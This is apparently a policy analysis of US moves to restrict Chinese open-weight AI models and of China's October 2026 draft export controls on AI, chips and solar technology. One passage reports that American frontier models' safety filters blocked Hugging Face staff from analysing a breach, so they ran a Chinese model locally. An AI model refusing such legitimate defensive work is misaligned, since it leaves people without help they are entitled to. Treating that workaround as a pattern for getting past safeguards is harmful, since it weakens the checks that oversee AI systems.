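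"Share Threat Information and Strengthen Defenses" is the longest group, and most of the measures its title describes would leave companies free to choose which models they use. The chairs also want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically. "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction" targets developers who copy American models. It would affect American users only if the penalty also barred them from dealing with the developer. The last group is "Set Durable Rules and Work with Allies".

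Smalley lists one outright restriction on use, a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure. In an announcement carried by Targeted News Service, the Homeland Security Committee urged their removal from federal systems and high-risk critical infrastructure. Airbnb and DoorDash could therefore keep their Chinese models for ordinary business. The remedy is modest, given that the select committee announced the report under a headline about American companies becoming "addicted", and it is close to what the chairs had told DoorDash in July.

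The report's emphasis is also odd given the chairs' second finding, that companies choose Chinese models partly because the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price they want. If so, an American alternative would reduce dependence more than any label, yet the chairs give it about one page and give tracking, threat information and defences about eight. Montgomery valued the report mainly for explaining the risks of not competing seriously in that market.

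Part of the chairs' security case also weakens the argument for restricting American companies. They write that an attacker breached several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Removing DeepSeek from American offices would not have stopped that attacker. Better defences might have, and so might DeepSeek keeping the model's weights private, but Congress cannot order it to do that.

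Think tanks have proposed other combinations of measures. In June the Center for a New American Security (CNAS (2026)) recommended that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release, and that cloud companies follow official testing practices for models from untrusted developers. An August CNAS (2026) article called for going "on offense" against China's developers as the more durable answer. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposed testing every model, American or Chinese, for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and making access to the American market depend on the results. Compared with the chairs' plan, this would be stricter on dangerous Chinese models and more lenient on harmless ones.

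### What the administration could do

According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), administration officials considered four measures in 2025. They could put several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, issue a security advisory, make American hosts liable for Chinese models, or use the Commerce Department's supply-chain powers against open-source models. Colleagues who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all four.

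The ideas came back in July 2026. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser and key opponent of them, had left, and security hawks had gained influence. On 16 July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost much less than comparable models. The renewed push began before that release, although Axios credited Kimi with reigniting it. On 8 July Cooper (2026), in *CNBC*, relayed a report that Washington wanted to restrict companies' use of Chinese AI.

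Fears about Kimi K3's cyber abilities were premature. A week after its release, the British and American government testing institutes jointly found that its hacking abilities were significantly below those of other frontier models, as Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported. The fears had a better basis by September, when, according to the House chairs, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview.

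David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, opposed the revival. He argued that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. A source close to the administration told Axios that those laboratories or their allies proposed a new way to ban open models every three to five months. These claims are a reason to check the laboratories' evidence carefully, but a restriction can be justified even if a company profits from it.

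Putting a laboratory on the Entity List limits what Americans may send to it but does not stop them from downloading its models, although press accounts have described a listing as a way to cut off access to them. A listing could still discourage a company from working with the laboratory on technical problems, and cautious lawyers often advise against any dealings with listed firms.

The Commerce Department added Zhipu to its Entity List in January 2025, but the listing did not keep Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open models, from using Zhipu's released weights for a sensitive job. After intruders broke into Hugging Face, its staff tried to analyse the attack with American frontier models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work. The staff then ran Zhipu's GLM 5.2 on their own hardware instead, Lawfare reported.

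A committee from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides on listings. It had made few under the second Trump administration, according to a Reuters report carried by the Malay Mail (2026) in June. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that no Chinese developer had been listed over distillation by mid-October.

An executive order that Trump signed in 2019 lets the Commerce Department block or set conditions on transactions in foreign adversaries' information and communications technology and services (ICTS) that pose an undue risk. The department used this supply-chain authority in 2024 to ban sales of Kaspersky's Russian antivirus software, and in January 2025 to issue a rule against Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars.

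Commerce's ICTS authority is the option best suited to restricting what American companies run. The 2019 order covers installing and using a technology as well as buying it, so it may also cover free downloads. Commerce drafted rules aimed at Chinese open-source models and circulated them within the administration in the summer of 2025. Axios did not name the legal basis in its report on the drafts, but its description fits ICTS. The department has not published them. A rule broad enough to cover every modified copy of a Chinese model would affect far more companies than the Kaspersky ban did.

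**Liability for hosts.** The White House also considered an order under which American companies could host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for a breach. A careful lawyer would not let a cloud company guarantee that any model is secure, so the condition might amount to a ban in practice. It would apply to the American providers that run Qwen for companies such as Airbnb. It is less clear whether a company running a model only for itself would count as a host.

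The president can set terms for federal agencies and their contractors fairly easily, but would need statutory authority to impose them on everyone else. The emergency economic powers behind the ICTS order might provide that authority. In August, Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) still listed the liability order as a tool available to the government. There is no sign that the president has signed such an order.

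The US government can refuse to buy products that contain Chinese models. This raises fewer legal problems than a ban because the government is acting as a customer. It can also affect products sold to other customers, since a software company may not want to maintain a separate version for federal buyers. One source told Axios that the real policy was "slower and more durable" than a ban and combined procurement rules, threats of listing and public pressure.

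In December 2025, Garbarino, Moolenaar and other Republicans asked the Pentagon to name DeepSeek and 16 other firms as Chinese military companies, which would limit the department's ability to contract with them.

**Security warnings.** In 2025 the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director considered an advisory on Chinese laboratories. An advisory is not binding, but a company that ignores one and then suffers a breach will have to justify its decision to customers and insurers. This option has progressed furthest. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory, which the House chairs used in their investigation.

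**Public disclosure.** The newest idea, which the Treasury and OSTP have discussed, is to make US firms disclose their use of Chinese AI in website notices. Reuters revealed it on 18 November, according to the date on The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Three people described the plan to Reuters as a way to discourage the use of Chinese models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. President Xi had made a state visit to the White House less than two months before the Reuters report.

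The officials would need to find a legal basis. OSTP advises the president and does not regulate companies, and the Treasury has no obvious general power over what a travel company puts on its website. A notice could also mislead customers if it left out whether their messages go to China. Moolenaar welcomed the plan as "an important step" but argued that risks remain even when American companies run the models on their own infrastructure. If he is right, customers would learn of the risk from a notice, but the notice would reduce it only if embarrassment led the company to switch models.

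Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said in July that the administration could sanction Chinese AI companies if it found that they had stolen intellectual property through distillation. Full blocking sanctions freeze a company's American assets and generally bar Americans from dealing with it, so they would come closer than the Entity List does to the effect that press accounts attribute to the list. AsiaOne reported that, as of 20 November, officials had not taken punitive action against Chinese AI companies over the spread of their models.

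### Bills and government bans

| Measure | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State device bans, from January 2025 | DeepSeek's app on state-owned phones and computers | In force in several states |
| Defence authorisation act for 2026 | DeepSeek's AI in Pentagon systems | In force since December 2025 |
| Federal ban on DeepSeek | Government agencies | Reported in October 2026 |
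| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027 | Models from ten named Chinese developers, and models derived from them, at the Pentagon | Proposed |
| China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) | Chinese models, and software built on them, across the federal government | Proposed on 1 October 2026 |
| Bill to promote American open-source models | No restriction; it would also publicise the risks of Chinese models | Proposed; moving through Congress in September 2026 |

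Texas banned DeepSeek from state devices in January 2025, and New York and Virginia followed in February. The Navy and NASA told their staff not to use it at about the same time. These early bans mostly address employees using DeepSeek's app on work phones, and do little about American products that run on Chinese weights. In September 2026 Reuters found that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help the public search proposed regulations, though the FBI had accused the model's developer of copying Anthropic's technology.

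The pending bills try to close that gap. Section 1651 names DeepSeek, Baidu, Zhipu, Moonshot, 01.ai, MiniMax, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Xiaomi, according to Zhou. It also covers "derivative models", which are made from a restricted model by training it further, distilling it, merging its weights with another model's, or compressing its weights. A developer could not avoid the restrictions by renaming Kimi and retraining it a little. A derivative must be "substantially derived" from the restricted model, which officials may find hard to judge when a developer mixes Chinese models' outputs with much other training data.

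Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Nick LaLota, a Republican, introduced the China FIREWALL Act. It would require federal agencies to remove covered models and stop buying software that relies on them, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. The White House budget office would have 60 days after enactment to write the rules. The bill could affect products sold by major federal contractors. SpaceX, for example, has bought Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, and the government could probably not buy a version of Cursor that runs on Composer 2. SpaceX could still sell that version to private companies.

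Congress is also considering a bill to promote American models and publicise the risks of Chinese alternatives, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The bill resembles the least restrictive parts of the House chairs' programme.

The defence bill is the most likely vehicle for a binding restriction, because Congress passes one nearly every year and The Star's *China competition looms large in 2027 US defence bill* (2026) listed AI among the bill's main China provisions. According to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026), the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October. Congress was still working on the bill on 8 December, the date of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization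 Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Section 1651 will bind the Pentagon only if the final act includes it. The FIREWALL Act has less time, because it will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January.

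## Beijing's case for keeping its best models under national control

China's commerce and science ministries are deciding which AI models may leave the country. On 16 October 2026 they published Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to the Catalogue, the list of technologies that Chinese companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Of the 40, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The additions are a draft, but the announcement also requires companies to register before exporting any of the 40 technologies, and that requirement took effect the same day.

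Press coverage sometimes blurred the difference. The headline *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) gave the impression that the restrictions themselves were in force.

### Misuse, and what other countries do

The commerce ministry's spokesperson cited safety first, saying attackers could use some of the listed technologies, such as AI that writes malicious code and keeps altering it, against critical infrastructure, the defence industry and government systems. If non-state groups got hold of these technologies, the spokesperson said, the harm could spread beyond China and threaten "humanity's common security", as Xie and Huang reported.

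American officials used much the same argument for the June order against Anthropic. Both governments worry about AI that breaks into computers, though Washington named foreign military intelligence as the likely culprit and Beijing named non-state groups and "malicious entities". The argument fits some entries on the Chinese list much better than others. It fits a tool that disguises malicious code, which criminals would plainly want. It is harder to see why ranking ninth in the world on general benchmarks should mean a model needs a licence, since those benchmarks measure how capable a model is and are a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

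The second official reason is that China is following international practice. According to the ministry's question-and-answer text, the major economies all control exports of AI, biomedical and solar technology to some degree. This is true of AI chips, but there is little precedent for controlling models. Washington rescinded its 2025 rule on model weights before anyone had to comply, and its June order lasted 18 days. The rescinded rule used the same compute threshold as the Chinese draft.

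The ministry also calls the revision routine and says it targets no country. It has revised the Catalogue several times since 2001, but it timed one of those revisions to suit a dispute. In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. Two weeks later the ministry added personalised recommendation technology to the Catalogue, which gave Beijing a say in any sale that included TikTok's algorithm.

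### A national asset

Chinese commentators are more open than the ministry about wanting to keep valuable technology in the country. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, quotes analysts who say that China used to import most of its advanced technology but now exports it too, so it needs to stop core technologies from flowing out. AsiaOne likewise described the draft as a move to limit transfers of tools that Beijing considers vital to its competition with Washington.

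The fullest semi-official explanation is Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from an account linked to the state broadcaster. It says that in the long term the system would help regulators learn to spot and stop sensitive transfers that companies disguise as ordinary business deals, and would give China influence over international rules because it would have a worked-out set of its own. Rong's magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026) adds that the list gives China a bargaining chip in international talks on AI. This is a journalist's interpretation, but it is plausible because a government with export controls can offer to relax them.

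Yuyuan Tantian argues that Washington sorts buyers by country and alliance, while China sets numerical thresholds that apply to everyone. The contrast is partly fair, because a model with three trillion parameters would need a licence whether the buyer was in Canada or Kenya. But the buyer's country will still matter. The ministry has promised extra help for exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, and exporters must tell the ministry who the recipient is and where.

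According to press accounts, Beijing is also motivated by fear of what Claude Mythos could do to Chinese systems. That fear would be reasonable, because Anthropic gives Mythos only to selected defenders, none of them in mainland China. When those defenders fix flaws in software used worldwide, Chinese users benefit once they install the patches. But the defenders presumably have much less reason to search software that only Chinese banks and ministries use, so an attacker with a comparable model might be the first to search it.

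A Chinese export control can't directly stop an American model from attacking a Chinese bank, but some entries in the draft would help indirectly. The draft would ban the export of high-performance AI agents (systems that carry out a task in many steps, often using other software) made mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. If such agents guard Chinese networks, keeping them in China makes it harder for an attacker to study them. The draft would also restrict AI that helps find software vulnerabilities, the skill Mythos is best known for. The spokesperson didn't name Mythos or any other American model when explaining the draft.

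### The Manus case

The case of Manus, an AI agent developed in China, illustrates Beijing's worry about disguised transfers. Manus attracted wide attention in the spring of 2025. That summer the company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore, and in December the American company Meta announced it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. According to Rong, several Chinese agencies opened an investigation within two weeks. In April 2026 the office that reviews the security of foreign investments, part of China's National Development and Reform Commission, prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that it had ended the arrangement and was independent again.

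A research institute at Fudan University in Shanghai had criticised this kind of move as going abroad by "taking a bath", meaning that the company washes off its Chinese origin before a foreign buyer acquires it. The government succeeded in having the purchase undone, but by the time it stepped in, the staff had been in Singapore for months, and presumably the technology had too. Undoing the purchase returns the company to its old owners, but Meta's engineers keep whatever they learned in the meantime.

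Rong argues that the Manus case pushed Beijing to replace one-off interventions with standing rules. One set, the State Council's outbound investment regulations, took effect on 1 July 2026 and governs what companies do with their shares and staff. The Catalogue would define which technologies count as sensitive. Under the October registration duty, a company in Manus's position would have to notify the ministry when it transferred listed technology to its Singapore company, well before any American buyer appeared.

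It is less certain that the draft would have covered Manus itself. Manus relied heavily on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, so the tests for large models would not have applied. The government would have had to show that the agent met separate thresholds for planning, cooperation or tool use.

### From the July meetings to the October draft

Drafting began in the first half of 2026, according to Yuyuan Tantian. The first public sign was the July reports that the ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign downloads of their best models. Later that month, TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that the ministry was also consulting semiconductor companies.

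*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), published in August by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, concluded that Beijing was moving towards a tiered system that legal experts had proposed. Under that system, developers could release basic models freely, frontier models would first have to pass a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China.

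Cheung and Wang also explain why Beijing would hesitate to go further. Chinese developers have less computing power than American ones, and open release makes up for part of the shortage. It also gives Chinese chipmakers well-known models to tune their chips for. Cheung and Wang cite leading Chinese AI founders who say the shortage has left China about two years behind the United States. In July, though, CNBC reported near-parity for Kimi K3, and founders who want more chips have a motive to stress the shortage.

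The October draft keeps the outline of the tiers but is less strict on open models than the July reports had suggested. A developer that wants to publish a frontier model would need a licence, but the ministry intends to grant it almost automatically once the developer files. Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, two lawyers from the Beijing firm Dacheng who took part in the discussions, told Yuyuan Tantian that officials kept adjusting the AI entries as the industry changed. They said the published version reflected many of the concerns companies had raised. The earlier drafts are not public, so it's hard to know how much the companies influenced the ministry, but a retreat from limits on downloads would fit the lawyers' account.

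### The duty to register

Since 16 October, a company must register on the commerce ministry's website before it exports any technology on the draft list. In the announcement, MOFCOM (2026) set out four situations that trigger the duty:

- The company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling a patent.
- It licenses technology held in China for use abroad.
- The owner of the technology, or whoever controls that owner, becomes a foreign entity.
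- The ministry tells the company to register for some other reason.

The third situation covers sales like that of Manus. In the fourth, the ministry can extend the duty to a particular company by sending it a notice, much as BIS did to Anthropic with its "is informed" letter, though the Chinese notice would require only paperwork. The duty also covers exports that had begun but were unfinished on 16 October.

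The form asks for the exporter and the recipient, the destination, the technology and its intended use, and the expected value of the deal. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), an explainer that works from the Chinese text, stresses that registration is not a licence, and the announcement gives the ministry no express power to refuse a registration. Officials mainly learn what companies are exporting and to whom, which they can use when they write the final rules. They will probably also phone a company that registers a sensitive deal.

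At least two large developers have complied. MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models. Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek had also registered and that both companies had gone ahead with their releases, so registration and release evidently took no more than a week.

The duty lasts until the revised Catalogue takes effect, for which the ministry gave no date. According to Token Runner, the ministries had published neither an amended draft nor a final list by 28 October. Comments closed on 15 November.

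### What the draft would prohibit, restrict and leave alone

China controls technology exports through two overlapping systems, according to *AI 企业出海（三）*, a guide from the law firm Han Kun (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The Catalogue falls under the system based on the Foreign Trade Law. The Export Control Law covers dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, so it could still require a licence for a model not covered by the Catalogue. The guide noted in April that regulators had already begun to examine exports of core AI technology more closely, even when its ownership did not change.

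The draft would prohibit exports of 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict exports of the other 26. A company can export a restricted technology if it gets a licence, but the ordinary procedure is slow. China's technology trade regulations require the exporter to get approval before starting substantive negotiations with the foreign buyer, and again after the two have signed a contract.

| Treatment under the draft | AI technologies and activities |
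|---|---|
| Prohibited | AI that generates and alters malicious code; models trained on "core data" and then offered as a service; high-performance agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work |
| Restricted (licence needed) | The most capable large models; models trained on "important data"; advanced agents; AI that helps find software vulnerabilities; design of advanced AI chips; technology for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips |
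| Restricted, but eligible for an automatic licence | New open-source releases; installation on the company's own overseas cloud; its own data centres abroad; having chips made abroad; joint research that uses foreign resources; work on international standards |
| Outside the controls | Selling a restricted model's answers through an API, app or website; lightweight versions on users' devices; technology already public; products made with listed technology |

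"Core data" and "important data" are categories from China's Data Security Law of 2021. Core data concerns national security, the lifelines of the economy or major public interests, and the law gives it the strictest protection. Important data is the next category down, roughly data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public health. Yuyuan Tantian notes that the data rules apply to a model of any size. A small medical model trained on a sensitive national health database could therefore face tighter limits than a huge chatbot trained on the public web. The technical reason is that people can sometimes get a model to reproduce passages from its training data, so exporting its weights may also export some of that data.

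The ministry's reassurance about APIs covers restricted models but not prohibited ones, so a company with a model trained on core data can't assume that it may sell access to foreigners.

According to Rong, agents would need a licence if they met any one of three sets of thresholds. The first covers systems that can break a job into at least 20 linked steps, with 80% accuracy in dividing up the work and a 90% success rate on the steps. The second covers systems that run at least 60 agents at once, keep them consistent with each other at least 85% of the time, and take no more than twice as long as a single agent. The third covers systems that can handle at least 200 outside tools, choose the right one 90% of the time, and succeed 90% of the time when combining three or more.

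These numbers are less exact than they look because an agent's score depends on who picks the tasks. The same agent might complete 95% of its steps when it books travel and 60% when it repairs software. Rong expects that office agents from Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu could qualify if the companies install them abroad. Another entry covers systems that make decisions quickly in changing situations and beat 90% of people at standard games. Tencent and NetEase have built such systems for video games. Companies could still export the games, but the decision engine behind them has obvious military uses and could need a licence.

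The draft treats chips the same way. It would restrict the design technology for AI chips made with 14-nanometre or finer processes, a stage the world's leading factories passed years ago. Under this list, Huawei could sell finished chips to a customer in Malaysia without a licence, but would need one to transfer the designs. A Chinese company that designed a data centre with 10,000 AI chips for a Gulf state would need permission to transfer the source code of the software that runs it.

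The draft offers near-automatic licences for open releases, which is hard to reconcile with either of Beijing's reasons for control. An open release makes a model available to anyone, including criminals, so officials would hardly license it this readily if they mainly feared misuse. They also would not let companies give models away if they mainly wanted to keep a national asset. The draft is better suited to stopping private transfers, in which a company sells or licenses something unpublished to a particular foreigner. It also requires developers to apply to the ministry before each major open release. The ministry may approve all of these releases for now, but it could later become stricter without a new law.

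### Three tests for a restricted model

A large model would need an export licence if it met any one of these tests:

1. The developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it.
2. It has at least 2 trillion parameters. (A model's parameters are, for practical purposes, its weights.)
3. Its capability is at a "globally leading level".

According to Token Runner, a note in the annex defines the third test as ranking in the global top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export. A model that ranks eighth in October may rank fifteenth by January, and its developer could then export it without a licence if it was also below the other two thresholds. The ministry has promised to remove outdated technologies from the Catalogue from time to time, and the ranking test would remove outdated models from control without any official having to act. New American releases would therefore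 loosen China's controls by pushing Chinese models down the rankings.

The ranking will also cause arguments. Public evaluations disagree with one another, and some list several versions of the same model separately, so ten places may go to only four or five developers. Unreleased models usually have no public rank, yet their private transfers are the ones the ministry has the most reason to examine. The ministry would have to test these models itself or rely on the developers' claims.

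Parameter counts are easier to check. Rong lists three Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. ERNIE is closed, so Baidu can't claim the exemption for public technology. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is too small to meet the size test, but Rong says it ranks in the top ten. DeepSeek has already published its weights, so the draft would not restrict them. Token Runner names no models because the ministry has named none.

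### Kimi K3 in five cases

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it passes the size test regardless of its rank. Moonshot has published K3's weights, so cases 2 and 3 below use a hypothetical private version of the same size, perhaps with further training for banks.

| Case | Under the draft | Registration now |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Moonshot sells K3's answers to foreigners through an API | No licence | Apparently not needed |
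| 2. It installs the private version on a German bank's machines | Ordinary licence | Needed, because the bank gets a licence to use it abroad |
| 3. It puts the private version on its own cloud in Singapore | Automatic licence may be available | Probably needed if a foreign subsidiary receives the rights |
| 4. It publishes the weights of a new version | Automatic licence | Needed, to judge by what MiniMax did |
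| 5. A foreign company uses the K3 weights that are already public | No licence | Not needed |

The German bank could get almost the same service in cases 1 and 2. If it uses the API, its messages go to Moonshot and the weights stay where they are. If it runs the model itself, the weights cross the border and Moonshot must apply for a licence. Banks have good reasons to keep customer data in-house, so the draft would make access hardest for the customers who are most careful about privacy.

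The Singapore case is easier because Moonshot would keep control of the machines and the weights. The spokesperson described the risk as relatively controllable when a company uses its own overseas cloud. That assessment doesn't obviously apply to a cloud that Moonshot rents from Amazon, because Amazon owns the computers.

The strangest case is a new open release. Publishing the weights of K3's successor would give everyone, including the German bank, what the bank asked for in case 2, yet Moonshot could expect permission almost at once. A company refused a licence for a private installation could try publishing the weights instead, if it were willing to give them away. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) also reports that models developers have already open-sourced are outside the rules, while future open releases can get an automatic licence.

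The last case is simple for the K3 file itself but less so for the work around it. If Moonshot's engineers retrain the public weights on the German bank's records and install the result, the retrained version is not public, and neither is the know-how the engineers bring. Such cases illustrate the need for clearer practical guidance, which the lawyers who spoke to Yuyuan Tantian said is what companies now mostly want.

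### Why the compute test would rarely decide the matter

The 10^26 threshold sounds like the most demanding of the three tests, and for the way Chinese developers now build models it is. A standard estimate of the computing needed to train a model is:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, about two to make the prediction and about four to work out how to correct the model.

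The formula includes only the parameters used to process each token. Most of the largest Chinese models use a design called mixture of experts, which divides the network into many parts and sends each token through only a few of them. Kimi K2, the 2025 model from the same family as K3, has about 1 trillion parameters but uses 32 billion for any one token. Moonshot trained it on about 15.5 trillion tokens, so the formula gives roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, or 3% of the threshold.

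Now take a model with 50 billion active parameters. Each token costs 6 × 50 billion, or 300 billion operations, so reaching 10^26 would take:

10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3.33 × 10^14 tokens

That is about 333 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion, a large amount at the time. A developer would need more than nine times as much text, and its model would probably exceed 2 trillion total parameters or rank in the top ten long before reaching that amount.

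The result depends heavily on K3's design, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. If all 2.8 trillion were active, the model would reach the threshold after training on about 6 trillion tokens, less than half of what Moonshot used for K2. The formula also leaves out some of the later training, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes. Developers have been spending more on that stage, so the compute test could matter more in future.

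For the next few years, though, most cases will probably depend on a model's size and rank. A developer can stay under the size limit by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters, with little loss of quality. The ranking is harder to avoid, because a developer can stay out of the top ten only by having a worse model.

### American models in China

China's rules on foreign models at home are older than the export draft. The 2023 interim measures on generative AI don't list banned American models, but they set conditions that an American company would find very hard to accept. A provider must uphold "core socialist values" and keep its model from producing anything that incites subversion of the state. In practice, the model would have to refuse or deflect questions about Tiananmen Square, and the developer would have to show the authorities that it does. A foreign-owned provider must also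 comply with the rules on foreign investment.

Apple, an American company, plans to offer AI to Chinese customers by using a Chinese model. According to headlines carried by Caixin, its former chief executive, Tim Cook, said that Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features on its phones, would use Alibaba's Qwen in China. The headlines also said Apple planned to release a test version there at the end of October.

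The measures don't cover a Chinese firm that uses American models only internally, but using a hosted model is still legally risky because every prompt sends data abroad. A company must pass a government security assessment before sending important data out of China. An engineer who pastes a power company's network plans into Claude could break that rule, even though no rule forbids using Claude.

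It is hard to tell how much these limits hold back American models, because the leading American developers refuse to serve mainland China anyway.

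## The case for leaving access open, and what restrictions would cost

Americans who oppose restricting access to Chinese models mostly build products on them, sell the chips and cloud services that run them, or fear that OpenAI and Anthropic would charge more without the competition. Many researchers who study open models also oppose restrictions, as does the Chinese government, at least when it comes to American ones.

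### Who opposes restriction, and why

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, is the best-known opponent of restrictions. In July he described the market for closed models as a duopoly by revenue, and he sees downloadable models as the main check on it. Many founders and investors share his worry. Their AI bills are climbing, and they don't want to rely on one or two suppliers, according to Axios' *The call for U.S. open sourced players* (2026).

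Sacks's most practical argument concerns American products built on Chinese model weights. In a podcast quoted in ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), he said that Cursor and Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, both began with Kimi K2.5 and trained it further on their own data. In August he added Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers. He said Harvey trained Kimi K3 on legal data and got top-tier results on legal benchmarks at a fraction of the cost of closed frontier models, according to the brokerage site Webull. If Washington treated Kimi as stolen property, these products would be tainted too, which Sacks called "a dagger through the heart" of American open source.

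That is an exaggeration, because a start-up can begin with an American open model and accept a somewhat weaker product. But Sacks is right that a restriction on Chinese models would also affect the models American companies build on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill covers anything substantially derived from a listed developer's model, so the Pentagon probably couldn't use a Harvey model built on Kimi.

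Sacks's argument against government approval of new models is weaker. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) summarised his view as a warning that America was creating an approval process that Beijing would never go through. Three months later Beijing proposed its own approval process, although the near-automatic licence for open releases would cause Chinese developers little delay.

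The broadest statement against restriction is Microsoft's open letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August. The signatories argue that open weights let a business use a small, cheap model for routine work and an expensive one only for hard problems. They also want customers to be able to keep their own data and avoid being locked into one supplier. They concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace.

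*The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, by the venture capital firm Foundation Capital, points out that the letter never mentions China. A government could agree with the whole letter and still ban Kimi, as long as it left American open models alone. The omission presumably made the letter easier to sign for companies that sell to the Pentagon, such as Palantir.

The letter's signatories warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The June order, six weeks before the letter, strengthened this argument. It left even Anthropic's American customers without Fable, while a company that ran its own copy of an open model lost no access.

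Researchers also want access because they can open up a downloaded model, change it and measure the effects, which a hosted model does not allow. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". An exemption for research would address much of this concern, and the China FIREWALL Act already contains one for security research on government systems. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* objects to restrictions on principle. The organisation, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, says American laboratories should win customers with better products rather than ask the government to shut foreign ones out.

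Chinese officials and commentators say restrictions would fail and would hurt Americans. The embassy in Washington told Reuters that politicising technology would "only stifle global AI advances". Zhou Mi, a researcher at a trade academy in Beijing, argued that American companies benefit from Chinese models and that a ban would be hard to enforce (Zhang, 2026, *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, Global Times). In the same article, Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said AI could become an international public good. That position has been harder to defend since another Chinese ministry proposed licences in October for exporting the country's best models, but Zhou's argument that American companies benefit does not depend on it.

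### Commercial interests

Nearly everyone in this argument has money at stake. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) doubted the high-minded reasons technology executives gave and pointed out that Nvidia sells more chips when more people run capable models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share the open letter. Amazon and Microsoft rent out computers that run open models. DoorDash also signed the letter, around the time the House chairs wrote to ask about its use of Kimi.

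Developers of closed models would gain from a ban. A company that can't use Kimi may well buy Claude or GPT, and stricter scrutiny of open models would mostly fall on their competitors. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described the two companies as aligned in warning policymakers about powerful open weights. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, correctly argues that a developer can't revoke access to released weights, repair their safeguards or stop misuse, but this argument also favours Anthropic's business.

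The alliance was looser than the headline suggested. Three days after the article appeared, OpenAI and Google signed the open letter. OpenAI has released an open-weight model, and it told Axios that Chinese progress was not an argument against openness. Anthropic did not sign and issued its own statement. Amazon signed, and both it and Google are large investors in Anthropic, so a stake in a closed lab does not determine a company's position.

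The House chairs cite a Forbes estimate that American data-labelling firms, which pay people to write and grade training examples, earn about $500 million a year from Chinese laboratories. These firms would lose sales if Washington sanctioned those laboratories.

### How many American companies use Chinese models

Published adoption figures look inconsistent because they count different things. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the House chairs found Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the past year from the leading repository of open models. Lambert and Brand (2026), who tracked about 1,500 of the main open models, found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then widened their lead. A download counts the same whether it is for a hobbyist's experiment or a product with millions of users.

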